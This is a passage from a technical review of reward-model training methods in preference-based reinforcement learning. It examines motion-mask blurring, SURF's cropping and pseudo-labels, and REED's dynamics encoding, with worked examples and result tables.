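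| Previous frame | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Current frame | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Current frame, all pixels blurred | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Only changed pixels blurred | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 5 |
| Only unchanged pixels blurred | 2.25 | 9 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The mask marks pixel 2, which the object has entered, and pixel 3, which it has left. The blur formula as printed then gives the fifth row of the table. It smears the moving object over two pixels and leaves the goal marker sharp.

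This is the opposite of what the method is supposed to do. Verma and Kambhampati write that they perturb the style pixels and that the reward model should ignore changes in unimportant regions. Since the mask stands for the content, the blur should apply where the mask is 0, as in the last row. Their conference poster supports this reading, because it describes the altered regions as irrelevant and suggests that regions that do not change are irrelevant. However, their workshop version has the same formula and does not indicate that the mask should be inverted. It is unclear from the paper alone which version of the formula produced the results.

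The difference matters because each version can hide something the reward depends on. Suppose the true reward rises as the object gets closer to the goal, and the blur is strong enough to give a pixel and its two neighbours equal weights. If the formula applies as printed, the altered frame is 0, 3, 3, 0, 5 whether the object has just moved from pixel 3 to pixel 2 or from pixel 2 to pixel 3. A reward model that is insensitive to the blur in both cases must therefore give the two original frames the same reward, although the object is closer to the goal at pixel 3.

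Blurring the unchanged pixels instead keeps the object's position clear but obscures the goal's. A goal marker at pixel 5 and one at pixel 4 both lead to the altered frame 3, 9, 0, 1.67, 1.67. A reward model insensitive to the blur would have to give the same reward in both cases, even though the object is three pixels from the goal in the first and two in the second. The effect would be milder in a full-size image, where a blur a few pixels wide hides only small differences in position.

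Hiding a static goal does no harm if the goal is in the same place in every episode, because the reward model can learn the location. Mountain Car, one of the three test tasks, has a fixed goal at the top of a hill, and the walking robot in another has no goal marker. The puck in Sweep Into is a harder case because its position varies between episodes and it lies still until the robot arm reaches it. Until then, the method as described would treat the puck as background.

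The mask can also miss parts of objects that do move. If a block of uniform colour moves one pixel to the right, from 9, 9, 9, 0, 0 to 0, 9, 9, 9, 0, only pixels 1 and 4 change, so the middle of the block counts as background. If nothing moves between two frames, for example because a robot has finished its task and stopped, the mask is empty. The printed formula would then leave the frame unchanged, while the version described in the text would blur all of it. A moving camera changes nearly every pixel, so the mask covers nearly the whole frame. Noise from a real camera would have the same effect, because the mask has no minimum threshold for change.

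Even a perfect motion mask would leave some misleading cues intact. The reward model that Tien and colleagues trained on Reacher gave extra reward for a fast-spinning arm. In images, the arm's pixels change as it spins, so the method as described would count them as content and leave them unaltered. Blurring also does little to change the colour of a large object, so it would not stop a reward model from relying on a box's colour when it should rely on its size.

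### The mask in EXPAND

The formula's history suggests how the mismatch arose. Verma and Kambhampati had already used it in an algorithm called EXPAND (Explanation Augmented Feedback), in which a human trainer judges the agent's actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the parts of the image that matter. The mask, M, is 1 inside the boxes. *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2020), which describes the first version of EXPAND, gives the same blur formula as the 2023 paper. But it also states that the negated mask, 1 − M, gives the image with blurred irrelevant regions, which the 2023 paper does not. The simplest explanation is that the negation was left out of the write-up but not the program, though only the code could confirm this.

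The two masks also differ in what they mark as relevant. One of EXPAND's test tasks is a grid world in which a taxi has to pick up the right passenger and drive to a destination. The boxes cover the taxi, the passenger and the destination. A motion mask would find only the taxi for most of the journey, because a waiting passenger and a destination do not move. Human boxes include these static objects, but they take work, whereas the motion mask requires none from the teacher. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 version of EXPAND, Guan, Verma and colleagues reduced this work with software that tracks objects from frame to frame, so that trainers only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. In a user study, they collected more than 2,000 judgements with boxes in 30 minutes.

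In EXPAND, the agent receives the game's own reward instead of learning a reward model. The trainer's judgements help it learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. As in the later method, the altered images have two uses. The Q-values should be the same for an original image and its altered copies, and the trainer's judgement of an action as good or bad should also hold for the altered copies.

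This approach has better evidence than the motion mask. In the 2020 experiments, with five runs per method, the taxi agent learned a near-optimal policy in about 140,000 steps, compared with about 220,000 for a version that used the judgements but not the boxes. On the video game Pong, the figures were about 170,000 and 230,000. When Guan and colleagues tested the two uses of the altered images separately, each improved on judgements alone, and combining them worked best. Using 12 altered copies per image instead of 5 made little difference. The 2021 version, tested on five tasks, needed about 35% fewer steps and 35% fewer judgements than training without boxes.

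In all of these comparisons, a program replaced the trainer and drew the boxes by fixed rules. The results show that blurring irrelevant regions can help when the mask is correct. They provide little evidence about masks based on motion, which can be wrong.

### Extra labelled pairs and an invariance penalty

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways of making a network insensitive to alterations in its input. Implicit regularisation trains the network on altered inputs alongside the originals, while explicit regularisation adds a loss term that grows when an alteration changes the output. Verma and Kambhampati use both implicit and explicit regularisation.

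For the implicit part, Verma and Kambhampati blur both segments of each labelled pair at the same strength and add the new pair to the training data with the old label. They do not report how many blur strengths they used, but with four, 1,000 labels would produce 5,000 labelled pairs. The extra pairs add only the assumption that the blur leaves the preference unchanged, since the teacher makes no new judgements. If the teacher mislabels a pair, every blurred copy has the same wrong label.

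The explicit part is an invariance constraint, a penalty for changes in the predicted reward:

L_I(τ) = (1 / |G|) Σ_σ ‖r̂(τ) − r̂(τ_σ)‖₂.

Here r̂(τ) is the list of predicted rewards at each step of the original segment, and r̂(τ_σ) is the same list for an altered copy. The double bars denote the Euclidean length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each step. The penalty averages this over the |G| blur strengths. The reward model then minimises

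L = 1 × L_CE + 0.6 × L_I,

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss on the preference labels, including those of the altered pairs.

The two parts are not interchangeable, as an example shows. Suppose that the predicted rewards sum to 2.0 over the preferred segment and 1.0 over the other, which gives the preference loss of 0.313 calculated earlier. Each segment has 50 frames, of which 49 have an altered version, and the blur raises the predicted reward of every altered frame by 0.1. The sums for the altered pair are then 6.9 and 5.9. Their difference is still 1.0, so the preference loss on the altered pair is also 0.313, and training on this extra labelled pair does not correct the error. The invariance penalty, however, equals √(49 × 0.1²) = 0.7 for each segment and adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the total loss, so correcting the error reduces the loss.

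The penalty also compares rewards step by step. If the blur moves some of the predicted reward from one frame to another within the segment, the sum stays the same but the penalty rises. The preference labels cannot be used to detect such a shift. The penalty only requires the reward to be divided among the frames in the same way in the original and the altered copies, so it does not show which frame deserves the reward.

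Both the extra pairs and the penalty use segments that the teacher has labelled. The extra pairs need a label to copy, but the penalty does not, so it could in principle cover every segment in PEBBLE's replay buffer. However, Verma and Kambhampati describe altering only segments from the preference data. This limits how much the method can help with distribution shift. A blurred frame shows the robot in the same position as the original, so if the policy later reaches positions that appear in no labelled clip, such as a spoon behind a person's head, the altered copies provide no information about their reward. The method can still make the reward model less sensitive to irrelevant pixels, which may help in new states too.

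### Why the predicted reward does not become constant

The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to ignore the image. A reward model that outputs 3 for every frame gives the same rewards to an original segment and all its altered copies, so L_I is zero for any mask and any blur strength. Such a reward is useless because every policy earns the same total over an episode of fixed length.

The preference loss discourages a constant reward. If the reward is constant, the sums over the two segments are always equal, the predicted probability is always 0.5, and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 on every pair with a clear preference. To reduce this loss, the reward model has to give the preferred segment a higher sum, so it must respond to some difference between the images. The total loss is lowest when the model responds only to differences that remain after blurring. Ties do not discourage a constant reward,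 because the loss on a tie is lowest when the two sums are equal.

How well the preference loss keeps the network from predicting a constant reward depends on the weight of the penalty. In the example with the raised rewards, the total loss is 0.313 + 0.42 = 0.733, which is higher than the 0.693 for a constant reward. The method is meant to teach the network to remove the effect of the blur while keeping the difference between the segments, which would lower the total to 0.313.

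The outcome is worse if the network cannot separate the two, for example because the blurred pixels contain the information that distinguishes the segments. Training can then reduce the penalty only by shrinking the rewards. If it could change only their scale, the lowest total loss in this example would be 0.680, with rewards at about a third of their original size and the predicted probability for the preferred segment down from 0.73 to 0.58. A badly chosen mask would therefore be more likely to weaken the learned reward than to flatten it completely.

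Guan and colleagues had pointed out the same danger in EXPAND, whose penalty on Q-values is also zero if the network gives every action in every state the same value. They gave that penalty a weight of 0.1 and the other two terms based on the trainer's feedback a weight of 1.0. Verma and Kambhampati's later method uses a weight of 0.6, which is not directly comparable because it applies to predicted rewards and a differently defined distance. They do not report trying other weights.

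### Results on three tasks

Verma and Kambhampati tested the method with image inputs on Mountain Car, Quadruped's walking task and Sweep Into, each from a different collection. Mountain Car is a small standard problem in which a car must climb from the bottom of a valley to the top of the hill on the right. A scripted oracle teacher gave 1,000 labels each on Mountain Car and Quadruped, and 10,000 on Sweep Into. The baseline was PEBBLE with the same number of labels. On Quadruped and Sweep Into, Verma and Kambhampati kept the training settings recommended for PEBBLE, which its developers had chosen mainly for joint readings as inputs.

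On all three tasks, the learning curves were higher with the altered segments than without them. On Quadruped, the largest gains came early in training, and on Sweep Into, an early gain lasted to the end. On Mountain Car, the method learned a reasonable reward after very few labels. An early advantage is plausible because the reward model has the fewest labels then, so an extra constraint can rule out more wrong reward functions.

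The size of the gain is hard to judge. Verma and Kambhampati call the study a preliminary investigation, present the results only as curves, and do not give the number of runs. In preference-based learning, two runs of the same algorithm can differ widely, so a gap between curves means little unless readers know how many runs each curve is based on.

The experiments also do not show which part of the method helped. No version used only the extra labelled pairs or only the invariance penalty, although the EXPAND experiments had included tests of this kind. The method was also not compared with ordinary augmentation, such as shifting or blurring the whole image without a mask. The appendix to the 2021 EXPAND paper describes two such baselines, random cropping and blurring the entire frame. This comparison is essential for the motion mask because ordinary augmentation also improved PEBBLE's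 results from images in the experiments of Metcalf and colleagues. The whole gain could therefore have come from altering the images at all, even if the mask contributed nothing or was applied the wrong way round.

PEBBLE may have been a very weak baseline on Sweep Into. Metcalf and colleagues found that it could not learn a useful reward from images on this task, so a method could beat it without performing well. Verma and Kambhampati say that their version of PEBBLE roughly matched the image-based PEBBLE results published with SURF.

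The experiments do not directly test the claim that the method makes the reward model robust, because every policy trained and acted in the same unaltered environment. A direct test would change the background, the lighting or the position of a static goal after training the reward model, then check whether its predictions still ranked behaviour correctly. A version of the method that blurred the goal could do well when the background or lighting changed but badly when the goal moved.

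It appears that no one has published a replication of the method or used it in a later study. Metcalf and colleagues compared their method with three other extensions of PEBBLE, but not with this one. Verma's own later work, *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024), uses a learned model of the environment to estimate which states in a segment are important, whereas the earlier method looked for important pixels within each frame.

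Later work has also tried starting from better visual features instead of altering the frames. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the reward model uses an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Learning from images was still more demanding. Training began with 150 comparisons, compared with 8 when the reward model received joint readings and similar state information directly from the simulator.

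## Cropping segments and adding predicted labels

SURF, Park and colleagues' 2022 extension of PEBBLE, crops segments in time, whereas blurring alters single frames. It also trains the reward model on unlabelled pairs, using the model's own predictions as labels. The algorithm can easily draw any number of these pairs from PEBBLE's replay buffer. SURF changes only how the reward model is trained, so it can also work with other preference-based algorithms.

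### Temporal cropping

SURF stores each labelled segment as 60 consecutive steps. Each time it trains on a labelled pair, it makes a new cropped version:

1. It draws a length at random between 45 and 55 steps and uses it for both segments.
2. It draws a starting point for each segment separately, anywhere that leaves room for a crop of that length.
3. It cuts out the two crops and gives them the teacher's original label.
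4. It computes the usual preference loss on the cropped pair.

The two crops need to be the same length because the predicted preference depends on the sum of rewards. If rewards are positive, a longer crop would have an advantage even if its behaviour were no better.

According to *PbRL*, a blog post that summarises the peer reviews of SURF, the teacher sees only the middle 50 of the 60 stored steps. Every crop therefore keeps at least 40 of the steps that the teacher saw and adds at most five others. One labelled pair can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs, but they overlap so heavily that they carry far less information than 1,441 separate labels.

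### When a crop reverses the preference

Suppose segment A has true rewards of 0, 0, 3 and 3 in its four steps, and segment B has a reward of 1 in each. A is better, by 6 to 4. If both crops contain only the first two steps, B is better, by 2 to 0, but the cropped pair still has the label that prefers A. Other starting points give different results:

| Two-step crop of A | Total for A | Total for any two-step crop of B | Original label |
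|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–2 | 0 | 2 | Wrong |
| Steps 2–3 | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| Steps 3–4 | 6 | 2 | Correct |

A third of the two-step crops are mislabelled. With three-step crops, A totals 3 or 6 and B always totals 3, so half the crops are ties and none reverses the preference. Longer crops are safer, and SURF removes at most a quarter of the stored segment. In the Control Suite, where each step earns between 0 and 1, cropping can change the difference between the two totals by at most 15, so it can reverse a preference between 50-step clips only if their true rewards differ by 15 or less.

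The assumption that cropping leaves the preference unchanged is most reasonable when behaviour is steady. If one robot walks throughout its clip and the other lies on the floor, any 45 steps lead to the same judgement. The assumption is less reasonable when the preference depends on a brief event, such as a puck dropping into a hole. If the event falls within the first or last ten steps that the teacher saw, some crops leave it out.

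Separate starting points cause another problem in tasks with stages. One crop can start up to 15 steps later in its segment than the other, so it may look better only because it shows a later stage. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) found a related problem with quality scores, which rate a single clip instead of comparing two. On one robot task, policies trained with one score per trajectory succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 48.0% when each step had a score based on the eight steps on either side. Even after a correction for the stage, the short-window scores depended on the stage as well as on how well the robot performed.

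Human teachers may also judge crops differently from a scripted teacher. Knox and colleagues found that people's choices follow regret more closely than summed reward. Regret is the return that a clip gives up compared with the best possible behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites this finding as a reason to compare whole trajectories when a program simulates the teacher. In the four-step example, the first two steps of A might be needed to reach the high rewards that follow. A person who recognised this could still prefer the first half of A despite its lower summed reward, so cropping would be safer with that person than with the scripted teacher.

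### Pseudo-labelling and the combined loss

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were a real label. For an unlabelled pair, SURF computes the Bradley–Terry probability from the predicted rewards and takes the segment with the higher probability as the preferred one. It keeps the pair only if that probability, the model's confidence, exceeds a threshold τ. The reward model then minimises

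L = L_CE(labelled pair, y) + λ · 1[confidence > τ] · L_CE(unlabelled pair, ŷ),

where y is the teacher's label, ŷ is the pseudo-label, and L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss. The term in square brackets is 1 if the confidence exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 and drew four unlabelled pairs for every labelled pair in a training batch. They used a threshold of 0.999 on Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah, and 0.99 on the other tasks.

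These thresholds are less strict than they look. A confidence of 0.99 requires the predicted total rewards of the two segments to differ by 4.6, and 0.999 requires 6.9. Over 50 steps, these differences average only 0.09 and 0.14 per step, while the model's rewards can range from −1 to 1.

According to the blog post, one reviewer asked why such confident pairs should help, since their loss is already close to zero. At a confidence of 0.99, the gradient with respect to the difference between the totals is only 0.01. Cropping is part of the answer, because SURF predicts the pseudo-label from the uncropped pair but computes the loss on the cropped one. If the model's confidence falls to 0.8 after cropping, the gradient rises to 0.2, and the update makes the two predictions more alike. This is a form of consistency regularisation, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered copies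 of the same input.

Park and colleagues found that pseudo-labels helped even without cropping, so cropping cannot be the whole explanation. They say pseudo-labels also make the model more confident about unlabelled pairs in general.

### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Pseudo-labels extend training to behaviour the teacher has not judged, but they contain no new information about the true reward. If the reward model is wrong about that behaviour, its pseudo-labels repeat the error.

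The feeding robot's reward model shows how this could happen. It gave more reward the further the spoon moved towards the back of the head. Suppose the replay buffer contains one clip in which the spoon stops at the mouth and another in which it moves past it. The model scores the second clip 5 higher, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.993 that the second clip is better. This passes a threshold of 0.99, so the pair receives a wrong pseudo-label, and training on it widens the difference. The model's predictions for similar pairs also become more confident, so more of them pass the threshold and add wrong pseudo-labels. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

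A correct label from the teacher for the same pair would produce a gradient about 150 times as large as the pseudo-label's, in the opposite direction. But SURF uses disagreement sampling to choose pairs for the teacher to label, so it is unlikely to select this pair if all three reward models are confidently wrong in the same way.

The threshold removes pairs the model is undecided about, including most pairs early in training, when the predicted rewards differ little. It does not measure how close a pair is to the labelled data or whether the prediction is right. SURF recomputes its pseudo-labels at every training step, so a wrong label can disappear as the model improves, but it has already influenced the model's training by then.

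Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, measured how much a threshold helps. They trained reward models on 100 labels and generated unlabelled pairs with a learned model of the environment. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, they compared the accuracy of the pseudo-labels under different filters:

| Filter | Average accuracy of pseudo-labels |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| Confidence threshold | 86.0% |
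| Agreement between three reward models | 85.1% |
| Confidence threshold and agreement | 87.4% |

The confidence threshold for these tasks was 0.95. If the model's confidence had matched its accuracy, at most 5% of the remaining pseudo-labels would have been wrong, but 14% were. SURF's thresholds are higher, so its error rate may be lower, but Park and colleagues do not report one.

Filtering still mattered for the reward model. In two locomotion datasets, its predictions were less accurate with unfiltered pseudo-labels than with the 100 real labels alone, and more accurate with filtered ones. Liu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the reward model's expected error. One term shrinks as the number of unlabelled pairs grows. Another is proportional to the share of wrong pseudo-labels, and adding unlabelled data does not reduce it.

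### SURF's results

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks, with the same number of labels for both methods and five runs of each. SURF did better on all six. On four of them it matched SAC, the same policy-learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

The paper's introduction highlights a success rate of about 100% for SURF and about 50% for PEBBLE with "only a few hundred preference queries", but it does not name the task. It must be Window Open, with 400 labels, because the results section describes this gap on that task and the other Meta-World tasks used 2,000, 4,000 or 10,000 labels. PEBBLE's developers had reported needing 2,500 labels to solve Window Open, about six times as many. This is a large reduction, but a few hundred labels were enough on only one of the six tasks, and Hammer, for example, used 10,000.

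On the Control Suite, SURF outperformed PEBBLE on the Walker and Quadruped walking tasks and the Cheetah running task, with budgets of 100 or 1,000 labels. Park and colleagues present these results as learning curves without a table of final scores, so the exact gains are hard to state. SURF helped at every budget they tested on Walker, from 50 to 400 labels, and helped most with 50 or 100.

They also tested the three Control Suite tasks with 84-by-84-pixel images as inputs, and SURF again improved on PEBBLE. On Walker, 200 labels were enough to match a policy trained on the true reward. For Walker and Quadruped, they chose more cautious settings than with joint readings, varying the crop length only between 48 and 52 steps and giving the pseudo-labels a tenth of the weight.

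On Walker with 100 labels, pseudo-labelling alone greatly improved PEBBLE's final performance and learning speed. Cropping helped with or without pseudo-labels, and using both worked best. Tests on Window Open with 400 labels and Hammer with 10,000 gave similar results.

On Walker with 100 labels, Park and colleagues also compared cropping with two ways of altering the joint readings. Random amplitude scaling, which multiplies the readings in a segment by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, improved PEBBLE but less than cropping did. Adding Gaussian noise made PEBBLE worse. Combining either method with cropping brought no further gain. Walker is a favourable task for cropping, because a steady gait looks much the same after a small shift in time.

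The settings affected results only moderately on Walker. A threshold of 0.95 gave worse results than 0.97 or higher, and seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair were slightly worse than four. Changing the weight λ had the largest effect, so the chosen value of 1 was probably not the best.

The "reward_update" setting also differs between the methods in the commands that Park and colleagues published. It is 50 for PEBBLE and 1,000 for SURF on Walker, and 10 and 20 on Hammer. The setting appears to control how long the reward model trains after each batch of labels. If the published experiments used these values, part of SURF's advantage may have come from longer training. The scripted teacher made no errors, so the experiments do not test what happens when cropping copies a wrong label or when a model trained on wrong labels produces pseudo-labels.

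### Small changes that reverse a label

One of SURF's reviewers thought it was too strong to assume that small alterations leave a preference unchanged, and Park and colleagues replied that cropping works well for images. In *STRAPPER*, Kang, He and colleagues (2023) argue that segments differ from images because a single step can outweigh all the others. For example, a smooth drive is better than an erratic one, unless the smooth driver hits a pedestrian. Clips of the smooth drive with and without the collision may be nearly identical, but their correct labels against the erratic drive are opposite. Kang and colleagues call this the similarity trap.

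Kang and colleagues added three forms of consistency regularisation to PEBBLE and compared them with pseudo-labelling alone. On Walker and Quadruped, all four methods improved on PEBBLE, and the three with consistency regularisation did at least as well as pseudo-labelling. On two manipulation tasks, these three did poorly. They attribute this to the precision manipulation requires, since a small difference can cause failure.

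The experiment supports their concern but does not test cropping. It instead multiplied the readings by a random factor between 0.995 and 1.005, with only three runs per method. Kang and colleagues also did not count how often an alteration reversed the correct label. Such a count is easy with a scripted teacher because the simulator can add up the true rewards of every cropped pair.

Their method, STRAPPER, keeps SURF's cropping and adds peer regularisation. This combines a random pair of segments with the label of another random pair, then subtracts the loss on this mismatched example from the total loss. A model that predicts 0.5 for everything has the same loss on real and mismatched examples, so the subtraction gives it no advantage. Confident, correct predictions give a low loss on real examples and a high one on mismatched examples, which lowers the total. STRAPPER matched or beat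 SURF on manipulation tasks but did worse on locomotion when it included this term. Kang and colleagues think that small differences rarely cause failure in locomotion and that the added term reduced exploration.

*PRIMT* (2025) uses small changes in timing for the opposite purpose. A language model edits a preferred trajectory, for example by making the robot hesitate briefly before it grasps a cube, and the reward model is trained to score the edited version lower. This does not necessarily contradict SURF, because *PRIMT* compares the edited clip with its original, while SURF compares an altered clip with a different segment. A short hesitation can make a clip worse than the original but still far better than one in which the robot drops the cube. The two assumptions conflict only when the original preference was slight.

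*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) uses a language model to generate imagined segments instead of altering recorded behaviour. Each imagined segment gets closer to the goal, and the algorithm stores it as preferred to a real one. The imagined segments need not obey physics. Pairing them with real segments produces clearer differences early in training, when all the real segments are similar, but the quality of the labels is limited by how well the language model interprets the task.

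### Pseudo-labels from outside the reward model

Confirmation bias arises because the reward model supplies its own labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives the labels from video similarity instead. Its method, VOTP, represents each clip using a network already trained on videos of everyday human activity. It then matches unlabelled clips with labelled ones using optimal transport, which minimises the total difference between matched items.

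Suppose the teacher preferred clip A to clip B, and VOTP has to label clips C and D. Each new clip splits a weight of 0.5 between A and B. C resembles A, so it assigns 0.4 to A and 0.1 to B. D resembles B, so it assigns 0.1 to A and 0.4 to B. The evidence for preferring C is the weight between C and A times the weight between D and B, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The evidence for preferring D is the product of the other two weights, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is 0.15, and dividing it by the largest possible difference, 0.25, gives a normalised score of 0.6. VOTP keeps a pseudo-label only if its score exceeds a threshold, which Luu and colleagues set between 0.15 and 0.45 in simulation. Raising the threshold generally improved the policy, until too few pseudo-labels remained.

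Luu and colleagues trained on fixed recordings with only ten labelled pairs per task, far fewer than in SURF's own experiments. SURF's pseudo-labels raised the average success rate on four Meta-World tasks from 31.0% to 51.0%, but on one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, they lowered the normalised score from 36.5 to 9.3. Luu and colleagues consider confirmation bias the likely cause. VOTP reached 67.6% on the Meta-World tasks and 91.1 on the Hopper dataset. Its labels can still be wrong when clips look alike but differ in a detail that matters to the teacher, but an error in the reward model no longer produces more labels that agree with it.

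Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a real robot arm. With five human labels, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts using VOTP and in five of ten using a reward model trained without pseudo-labels. With ten labels, it opened a drawer in seven attempts using VOTP and in five without pseudo-labels. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gain precisely.

*PerSPL* (2026) still uses the reward model to produce pseudo-labels but limits how long an error can last. It adjusts the model's confidence using only real labels. After each round of training, it replaces all the pseudo-labels and restarts the reward model from random weights, so errors can pass to the next round only through the new pseudo-labels.

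Related work on robot actions has also moved away from relying on confidence alone. *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) checks whether a predicted action is physically feasible and fits the instruction and the preceding movement. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) keeps predicted actions that successive versions of the policy agree on. Because these versions can make the same error, it trains the policy towards a set of acceptable actions instead of one exact prediction.

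## Teaching the reward model how the environment changes

PEBBLE's replay buffer contains a training signal that, unlike SURF's pseudo-labels, does not depend on the reward model's predictions. Each stored transition records the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. A network can learn to predict the next state from the current state and action without any labels.

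Metcalf and colleagues use this signal in REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), the method they compared with PEBBLE in the earlier experiments. An ordinary reward model scores each state-action pair separately and has no explicit information about what the action leads to. Metcalf and colleagues think that people judge outcomes, so REED first trains part of the reward model to predict outcomes, then builds on that part to fit the preferences.

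### How REED works

REED takes its prediction task from self-predictive representations (SPR), a 2020 method for training policies with less experience. The network predicts an encoding of the next state, which is a list of numbers that another part of the network computes from that state. With image inputs, this avoids having to predict every pixel.

REED runs each time the reward model is due for an update:

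1. It draws transitions (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) from the whole replay buffer, whether or not they belong to a labelled segment.
2. One small network encodes the state and another encodes the action. On Walker, the encodings contain 20 and 10 numbers.
3. A larger network combines the two into a state-action encoding, z.
4. A single linear layer predicts the encoding of the next state from z. This layer is deliberately simple, so that z itself has to contain the information about what happens next.
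5. The state encoder from step 2 encodes the actual next state. Further layers compress the predicted and actual encodings, to five numbers each on Walker. Training makes the compressed prediction ŷ match the compressed target y.
6. The reward model copies the networks from steps 2 and 3. The algorithm then selects new pairs for the teacher and fits the reward model to all the labels with the usual preference loss. A linear layer and a squashing function turn z into a reward between −1 and 1.

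PEBBLE's ordinary reward model takes the state and action together as one input, whereas REED first encodes them separately. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) explain in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, that this is done so that the target in step 5 encodes only the next state. If the target also included the next action, both it and the reward model would depend on the current policy.

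Metcalf and colleagues tested two losses for step 5. The distillation loss is

L_D = −cos(ŷ, sg(y)),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the target y as fixed. Training can move the prediction towards the target but cannot move the target towards the prediction.

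The contrastive loss also compares the transition with others in the batch:

L_C = −log [exp(cos(ŷ, sg(y)) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(y, ŷₖ) / τ)].

The sum runs over the predictions ŷₖ for other transitions, and the temperature τ is 0.005. The loss is low only if the prediction matches its own next state much better than the other predictions do.

### What unlabelled transitions add

Fifty labels cover at most 5,000 steps of behaviour, while a Walker run in these experiments lasts 500,000 steps. So by the end of training, the encoder can have learned from about a hundred times as many steps as the teacher has judged, including recent steps from states that don't appear in any labelled clip.

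Suppose a walking robot can regain its balance from two slightly different postures by applying different torques. The next states are nearly the same, so the two state-action encodings must agree in everything that the linear predictor uses. If the teacher has judged a clip containing one of these movements, the reward model is likely to give the other a similar reward. The rewards could still differ if the encodings differ in features that only the reward layer uses.

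Transitions show which outcomes are alike but not which are good. For the feeding robot, recordings of the spoon behind the person's head would teach an encoder how the spoon moves there, but the reward for that position would still be a guess. Training an encoder to predict the next state also preserves some features that the reward should ignore. In Reacher, the speed of the arm's joints was a distractor, but it helps predict where the arm will be next, so this training encourages a REED encoder to retain it.

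### Results with joint readings

Metcalf and colleagues added REED to PEBBLE and left PEBBLE's settings unchanged. With an oracle teacher and joint and position readings as inputs, the normalised returns, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
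| Quadruped, walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | Collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | Collapsed | 0.47 |

The contrastive figure for Quadruped with 50 labels comes from the paper's appendix. The main results table gives 0.31 for contrastive REED and 0.83 for MRN, a competing method. The 2022 version, which did not test MRN, also gives 0.83 for contrastive REED, with the same standard deviation, so the main table probably swaps the two entries. The table's overall average for contrastive REED is 0.64 using the 0.31 figure, and would be 0.69 using 0.83. For Walker with 1,000 labels, the appendix gives identical averages and standard deviations for the two losses with each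 of the six teachers, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

REED helped most on locomotion tasks with few labels. The gain of 0.45 on Walker with 50 labels is several times larger than the uncertainty from averaging only ten runs. On Cheetah with 500 labels, the gain of 0.08 is about as large as that uncertainty.

Metcalf and colleagues also say that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500. Their averages support this on Quadruped, where even the weaker version of REED scored 0.65 with 50 labels, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE with 500. On Walker and Cheetah, REED with 50 labels came closer to PEBBLE with 500 than PEBBLE with 50 did, but its best scores were still lower, at 0.66 and 0.70 against 0.74 and 0.86.

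The evidence is also mixed for their claim that REED is especially useful when some labels are wrong. REED usually helped with imperfect labels, but not consistently more than with correct ones. On Quadruped with 500 labels, contrastive REED raised the normalised return by 0.54 with the oracle teacher, 0.37 with the noisy teacher and 0.16 with the mistake teacher. On Cheetah with 50 labels, the gain was 0.35 with the oracle teacher, 0.42 with the noisy teacher and 0.25 with the mistake teacher.

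The gains were less consistent when Metcalf and colleagues added REED to the updated version of the 2017 algorithm. With 50 oracle labels, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on Walker with either loss and from 0.68 to at least 0.90 on Quadruped, but fell slightly on Cheetah. They attribute the generally smaller gains to slow policy learning, which gives the encoder less varied behaviour in the buffer to learn from.

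### Separating dynamics from extra training

REED gives the reward model an additional training task, trains it on all the agent's experience and changes its architecture. Any of these changes could help even if the network learns nothing useful about dynamics.

To test the effect of an additional task, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with image augmentation. The control network encoded a camera image and an altered copy of it, and the distillation loss made the two encodings agree. It trained on the agent's experience, as REED does, but never predicted what came next. The table gives normalised returns from image inputs, averaged over budgets of 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels:

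| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with image augmentation | REED (both losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43–0.46 |
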